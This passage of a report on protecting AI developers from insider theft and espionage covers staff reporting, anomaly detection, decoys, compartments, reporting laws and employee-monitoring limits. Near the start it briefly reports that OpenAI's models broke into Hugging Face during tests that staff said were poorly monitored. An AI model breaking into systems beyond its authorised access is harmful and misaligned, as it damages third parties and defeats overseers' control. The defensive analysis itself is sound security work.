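A developer learns about conversations outside its systems, such as a stranger's questions at a conference, mainly through staff reports. Employees don't report skilful elicitation because they don't notice it. People also fail to report suspicious behaviour they see, as many witnesses did in START's terrorism cases.

Staff may stop reporting if nobody acts on what they say. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) describes emails that two employees sent to executives months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The employees worried that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible so the models could be released on time. Outside researchers who found flaws in OpenAI's systems said the company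 initially disregarded them too. These warnings weren't about spies, but an employee who has seen a colleague's warning ignored has less reason to report a strange phone call.

Access logs can reveal probing by people who never ask anyone a question. Software can learn what each account normally does and flag departures from it, such as a new route into a restricted project or a jump in the amount of data someone opens. Security specialists call this user and entity behaviour analytics, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include it in their level 3 benchmark for protecting insights.

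Companies rarely publish logs of real thefts, so researchers often test anomaly-detection software on simulated logs, such as those published by CERT, the Carnegie Mellon centre that collects insider cases. One version covers about 4,000 imaginary employees, five of whom turn malicious. Tuor, Kaplan and colleagues used it in *Deep Learning for Unsupervised Insider Threat Detection in Structured Cybersecurity Data Streams* (2017). Their best model gave the malicious events an average anomaly score in the 95.53rd percentile, so about 4.5 percent of scores were higher. If the software scored all 4,000 employees once a day, roughly 180 people would score higher than the average malicious event. An analyst who spent ten minutes on each would need 30 hours to check one day's list.

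Real thieves may be harder to find than simulated ones. Linwei Ding copied documents at Google slowly, and they were close to his own work, so his copying might not have looked unusual. Software that learns from an account's past activity also has trouble with new employees, who have none, and with people who have just changed projects.

Searches may be a better clue than opened files. Malek Ben Salem and Salvatore Stolfo, computer scientists at Columbia University, reasoned that people know where their own files are, while an intruder on someone else's account has to search for them. In *Modeling User Search Behavior for Masquerade Detection* (2011), their software detected all the volunteers who played intruders, with a false-positive rate of 1.1 percent. At that rate, checking 4,000 accounts once a day would produce about 44 false alarms a day. The method works better for stolen accounts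 than for insiders, who already know where their own files are.

Queries to an internal assistant can show what a person wants to know, in their own words. An access log might record only that an engineer opened a calendar, while the query could name the visitor the engineer was looking for. Reviewers can compare several weeks of queries with the person's projects and ask the person's manager about any that don't fit. Reviewers won't see questions the person asks colleagues or a personal chatbot, such as the prompts about building a recorder in the OpenAI case. Developers have published little about how often such reviews find anything, so the reviews' error rate is unknown.

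### Decoys, room searches and suppliers

A decoy is a fake file, credential or record that nobody has an honest reason to open, so any use of it raises an alarm, and the security team doesn't need to know what is normal for each person. In *Combining Baiting and User Search Profiling Techniques for Masquerade Detection* (2012), Ben Salem and Stolfo added decoy files to their earlier search-profiling method. This cut false alarms by 36 percent and still detected nearly all the intruders. On 4,000 accounts, that would reduce the 44 daily false alarms to about 28.

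Decoys miss insiders who take only files they already use for their work. A search index, backup program or AI agent may also open a fake file without any person having chosen it, so the team should find out which program opened the file before questioning the account's owner.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend a variation called a canary trap for level 4. The company gives each person or team a slightly different version of a sensitive document, such as a training recipe with one altered setting. If a version turns up outside the company, the alteration shows whose copy leaked, but not who leaked it, since a thief could have taken the copy from an honest employee's account. The trap also works only after a leak, and only if the company sees the leaked version. An altered recipe could waste an honest team's computing time, so the company has to track which versions are safe to use.

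Room searches can find hidden devices, as a check at OpenAI did. If a company searches a room once a week, a device planted at a random time will record for three and a half days on average before the search. Searches don't catch people who record on phones they carry in and out, or visitors who memorize what they see and hear. Freedom Bunker's *OpenAI Says Employee Planted “Sophisticated” Recording Device In Office* (2026) points out that only OpenAI's own statement supports the claim that its AI models identified who planted the recorder, and that badge logs or camera footage might also have identified the person.

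Recruiters may notice an applicant whose references can't be verified, or two applicants with nearly the same work history, though neither sign would expose a planted candidate with a genuine record. Suppliers may see an attack on their systems before the developer does, but they may not report it unless their contract requires them to. A developer could ask suppliers to report failed attempts as well as successful ones, though a large supplier sees so many that the two companies would have to agree on which to report.

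### Why one team should read everything

The results of these methods reach different people. Recruiters hear about odd applicants, support staff hear about odd callers, and guards hear about strangers in the lobby. Similarly, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission regards signs of an approaching serious AI incident as often "dispersed, ephemeral, and easily lost" by the time a provider learns of the incident.

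Suppose three departments each receive one report, and each has a 50 percent chance of forwarding it to the security team. If they decide independently, the chance that all three reports arrive is 0.5³, or about 13 percent. If each department has a 90 percent chance of forwarding its report, the chance that all three arrive rises to about 73 percent. A single address for reports would avoid this loss, because employees could write to it directly without deciding whether an odd question was a matter for IT, HR or building security.

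By early 2024, OpenAI was hiring for a team to detect insider threats. MSPoweruser's *OpenAI now hires investigators to crack down on leakers from inside* describes a post for an investigator who would combine data from various sources and work discreetly with legal and HR staff. The advertisement doesn't show how well the team worked, and OpenAI's engineer allegedly searched for meeting rooms for weeks in 2026 before anyone found the recorder.

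The team has to handle duplicate reports differently from colleagues who fix software. When OpenAI used AI agents to look for flaws in its own systems, 37 percent of the findings duplicated others, and it merged them to save work. If two employees report the same question from a stranger, their reports may look like duplicates too, but the repetition could be the most important fact in either one. An analyst should merge reports only if they describe the same event.

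People who send in reports also need a reply, which the intelligence centres in GAO's study often didn't get. An analyst can tell an employee that a recruiter was genuine, or just thank them, without discussing a current investigation.

### Three reports and a long weekend

Suppose a developer with 2,000 staff gets three reports in the week before a long weekend. On Monday an engineer says a recruiter asked her which team looks after finished models, and when she declined to answer, he asked one of her colleagues. On Tuesday a support worker says a caller from the company's monitoring supplier asked who could approve access over the weekend, then hung up when she offered to call back. On Wednesday a manager says Sam, an engineer on another team, has been asking the internal assistant who on the models team will be on leave.

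An analyst notices that all three concern the same team and the same weekend. This is a reason to check them, though honest people also ask about cover for long weekends.

The analyst first checks who the strangers are and whether they are authorised. She calls the monitoring supplier on the number in its contract and learns that it employs nobody with the caller's name. The recruitment agency exists but has never heard of the recruiter. The head of security confirms that no authorised red team is working. These calls take less than an hour, and any of them might have revealed an innocent explanation.

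The analyst then preserves the evidence before questioning anyone close to Sam. Some systems delete their logs after a few weeks, and a person who learns of an investigation may delete messages sooner. The analyst copies the recruiter's messages, the support desk's phone log and Sam's queries, and notes who made each copy and when. The phone log provides the first real link, because the caller's number is the one the recruiter gave the engineer.

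Only the analyst, the head of security, a company lawyer and someone from HR know about the case. This keeps the investigation secret if Sam is involved and protects Sam's reputation if not. The manager who reported the queries learns that someone is looking into them and agrees not to discuss them.

The weekend is two days away, so the company narrows access before it knows the answer. It changes the weekend approvers, requires an extra approval for anything that touches the weights, and suspends permissions that nobody has used in 90 days. These changes apply to everybody on the affected systems, so Sam loses two old permissions, as do dozens of colleagues. The company notifies staff that it is tightening weekend access, which is accurate and accuses no one.

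The lawyer advises against reading Sam's private messages while there is an easier way to find out. The analyst asks Sam's manager to name the person arranging holiday cover, and the manager names Sam. Sam has been drawing up a rota of engineers who can fix urgent faults, and the drafts date from the same afternoons as the queries.

That leaves one phone number and two false identities. The lawyer reports them to the FBI, which can obtain phone company records that the company can't. The company warns its support desk and the models team about both stories. It takes no action against Sam, records the explanation beside the queries, and removes Sam's name from the file on the caller. It also tells the manager who reported Sam that Sam had a good reason for the questions.

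The company may never learn who the caller was. He could have been a thief's assistant or a dishonest salesman. The company didn't need to know to change the approvers, which took little effort and would have been sensible in either case.

Even without a rota, Sam would have deserved a chance to explain. A fair interview requires the company to say what it thinks the person did. According to The Indian Express, Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI fired, wrote that the company put nothing in writing and that a security guard took his badge and walked him out. OpenAI says it tolerates "good-faith mistakes", CBS News reports. The company may have had a reason to withhold details, such as protecting a witness, but an innocent person given no details would have had nothing specific to answer. A developer can reduce the risk of punishing an innocent employee by having someone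 outside the security team review the evidence and hear the employee's reply.

### RAND's controls and the cost of compartments

A response like this is easier if the company already limits access and keeps good records. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) sets out 262 controls for protecting model weights against organised criminals and insiders. RAND adapted them from Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security measures from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They address 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible. Developers could introduce the controls gradually over six to 12 months.

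RAND made a similar estimate in May 2024, when it named insider-threat programmes among several measures that few developers had widely adopted but all could adopt within a year. More than two years later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were still at or just below SL3. The estimates may be right about what is feasible but still be poor predictions of what companies will do, because companies also need the same engineers to build products.

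The 262 controls are meant to protect weights. To protect insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make compartmentalisation the central principle. In their example, a researcher named Dr. Chen chooses training data at an imaginary company. Another team there has a secret recipe for training models with much less computing power, and Chen needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the data.

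| Level of protection for insights | How Chen gets an answer | What a thief with control of her account could get |
|---|---|---|
| No compartments or basic security | A colleague pastes the whole recipe into a channel that dozens of people can read | The whole recipe |
| 1 | She opens the other team's files on a secure, logged system | The recipe and other teams' work |
| 2 | Her manager asks the other team's leader, who sends a summary | Her team's work and the summary |
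| 3 | The recipe's owner approves a summary without the secret details, and a monitored channel delivers it | Much the same, but requests to many teams would raise an alarm |
| 4 | Two people approve the summary, and her copy carries a unique mark | Much the same, with other teams' data under separate encryption keys |
| 5 | An administrative office passes on her request, and two people supervise the transfer on a storage device | Much the same, with no network connection to the other team |

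Compartments make probing easier to see and less rewarding. At level 3, asking about another team's recipe requires an owner's approval, and a system records the request. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that the pattern of requests across compartments "is itself a signal". A new researcher who needs help from several teams would produce the same pattern, so the analyst would still have to ask what the requests were for.

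Compartments slow Chen's work. As a rough illustration, suppose 500 researchers each need two answers a week from other compartments, and each answer takes a colleague an hour to prepare. That is 1,000 hours a week, the work of 25 full-time people, or 5 percent of the research staff. The estimate leaves out the days Chen spends waiting and the ideas she might have had if she had seen the whole recipe. An AI assistant could prepare the answers faster, but it would need access to both compartments, which would create the leak described earlier.

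RAND's experts generally agreed that security was needed and that strong security was expensive, but they disagreed about whether a particular company's secrets justified the disruption. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think level 3 would be noticeable but comparable to what defence contractors already do. Levels 4 and 5 would change researchers' lives much more, with limits on foreign travel and remote work and possibly a requirement to live on site.

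Competition makes companies less willing to accept delay. Will DePue, who resigned as an OpenAI researcher in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", according to The Indian Express. A company that slows down alone may lose its lead to a rival, even if both would be better off with stronger protection.

### What OpenAI says it has done

OpenAI had compartmentalized some of its work before 2026, including its o1 model. According to a 2025 report by the Russian technology site Ferra, the company also kept critical systems offline, put fingerprint scanners on some rooms and required permission for outside internet connections.

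Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive who oversees product development, ordered production engineers to move to security work in August 2026, according to one of Reuters' sources. Neither the source's account nor OpenAI's reply includes the number of engineers or how long they will stay.

OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* describes a security sprint in which more than 250 people covered over 100 service areas. They closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day. AI agents searched for flaws, tried to reproduce them and wrote the repairs, while people reviewed the important changes. The agents reproduced 19.5 percent of the findings on running software, and OpenAI puts the false-positive rate after that test at 0.81 percent. Security teams can't run a comparable test on a suspicious question because they have no safe way to reproduce what the asker meant to do.

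On 3 November OpenAI said it was planning another sprint and would work with Cathedral, the start-up that had broken into Anthropic's systems. It also more than quadrupled its rewards for critical flaws, offering up to $172,000 for exceptional findings, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* (2026).

These efforts would mainly help against outsiders who break in through software. They wouldn't stop an employee from asking about executives' calendars. The wide access to code that worried OpenAI's staff is more relevant to insiders. The size and complexity of OpenAI's main repository may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now search it quickly. OpenAI told Reuters that the repository doesn't contain model weights.

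### Who has to hear about it

American defence contractors must report suspicious contacts even if nothing is missing. AI developers have no such general duty, although a developer with classified contracts may have a contractor's duties for that work.

| Arrangement | What triggers a report | Deadline | Does probing count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US defence contractors' rules | Someone appears to seek unauthorised access | Promptly | Yes |
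| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No |
| EU code of practice | A serious incident | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Not by itself |
| Frontier Model Forum | Members choose to share information | None | It could |

*California SB 53* (2025) counts the theft of model weights as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a spy copied a developer's best model and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft to the state under this heading. The law's section on whistleblowers has a wider definition that includes theft that damages property, but that definition helps decide which employees the law protects, not which incidents companies must report.

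SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that includes how they protect unreleased weights from theft by insiders and outsiders. They may leave out details that would endanger their security if published. A large developer that doesn't follow its own framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If it promised to monitor access to weights and didn't, the state could act without waiting for a theft. For a company with billions in revenue, the risk of losing a model is probably a stronger incentive than the fine.

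The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter requires signatories to protect their most advanced models from theft throughout the models' life and to deal with insider risks, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The reporting deadlines in the table come from the law firm BCLP. A theft of weights would probably count as a serious cybersecurity breach whether or not anybody was hurt, so a company might report a theft to the EU but not to California. The code doesn't require companies to report every odd email, but if the Commission wants them to track the signs that come before an incident, a record of earlier probing would help a company explain what happened.

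In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded in 2023 by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in advanced AI. A member could use the agreement to warn others about a false auditor or a new trick for fooling support desks. The forum publishes little about what members share, so outsiders can't tell how often they send such warnings.

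Such a warning might have helped against the criminal who went from one AI company to the next in search of an unreleased Claude model. But companies should be careful about sharing names. If a developer wrongly suspected an applicant and told its rivals, the applicant could be turned down for several jobs without knowing why. The method, the false story and the phone number are usually enough for another company to recognise the same caller, even without a name.

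### Limits on watching staff

A developer could catch more insiders by watching all its staff more closely. For level 4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a programme that combines building-entry logs, travel to high-risk places, unusual meetings and the content of staff communications. Employees with access to the most sensitive insights would also have to disclose relationships that might expose them to pressure. The programme would collect a lot of information about honest people, including their illnesses, debts and complaints about managers.

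The law limits some of this monitoring. Since 2023, California's consumer privacy law has given employees of large companies the right to learn what personal information their employer collects about them, with some exceptions. In Europe, data protection law requires employers to have a lawful reason for monitoring and to keep it proportionate. In 2017, the European Court of Human Rights ruled in the case of Bogdan Bărbulescu, a Romanian engineer, that courts should consider whether an employer had told staff about monitoring in advance. Staff who know that the company reviews assistant queries are also less likely to feel betrayed when an analyst asks about one.

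Monitoring can also expose whistleblowers whom the law protects. SB 53 protects employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not punish them for reporting catastrophic risks to the state attorney general, federal authorities or managers with the power to investigate. An employee preparing such a report may copy sensitive documents and ask other teams about security gaps, which could look like preparation for a theft. If the employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

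Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous channel for raising concerns and update them monthly. Somebody outside the security team should run the channel, because the team might identify the people who use it, even by accident, if it could read the logs.

Some checks reveal misuse without targeting anybody. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest compulsory holidays and job rotation for people with powerful access, so that a colleague who takes over may notice something odd. Truly random spot checks also treat everyone alike. When a developer needs to examine one person, it can start with access records and open private messages only after a lawyer and someone outside the security team have agreed on a written reason. It can also set a date for deleting that person's file if it finds no wrongdoing.

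A developer should count everyone it investigates, not just those it catches. For example, if Chinese-born engineers make up a fifth of the research staff but half of the people whose messages it has opened, someone independent should compare the reasons recorded in those cases with the reasons for not investigating other engineers.
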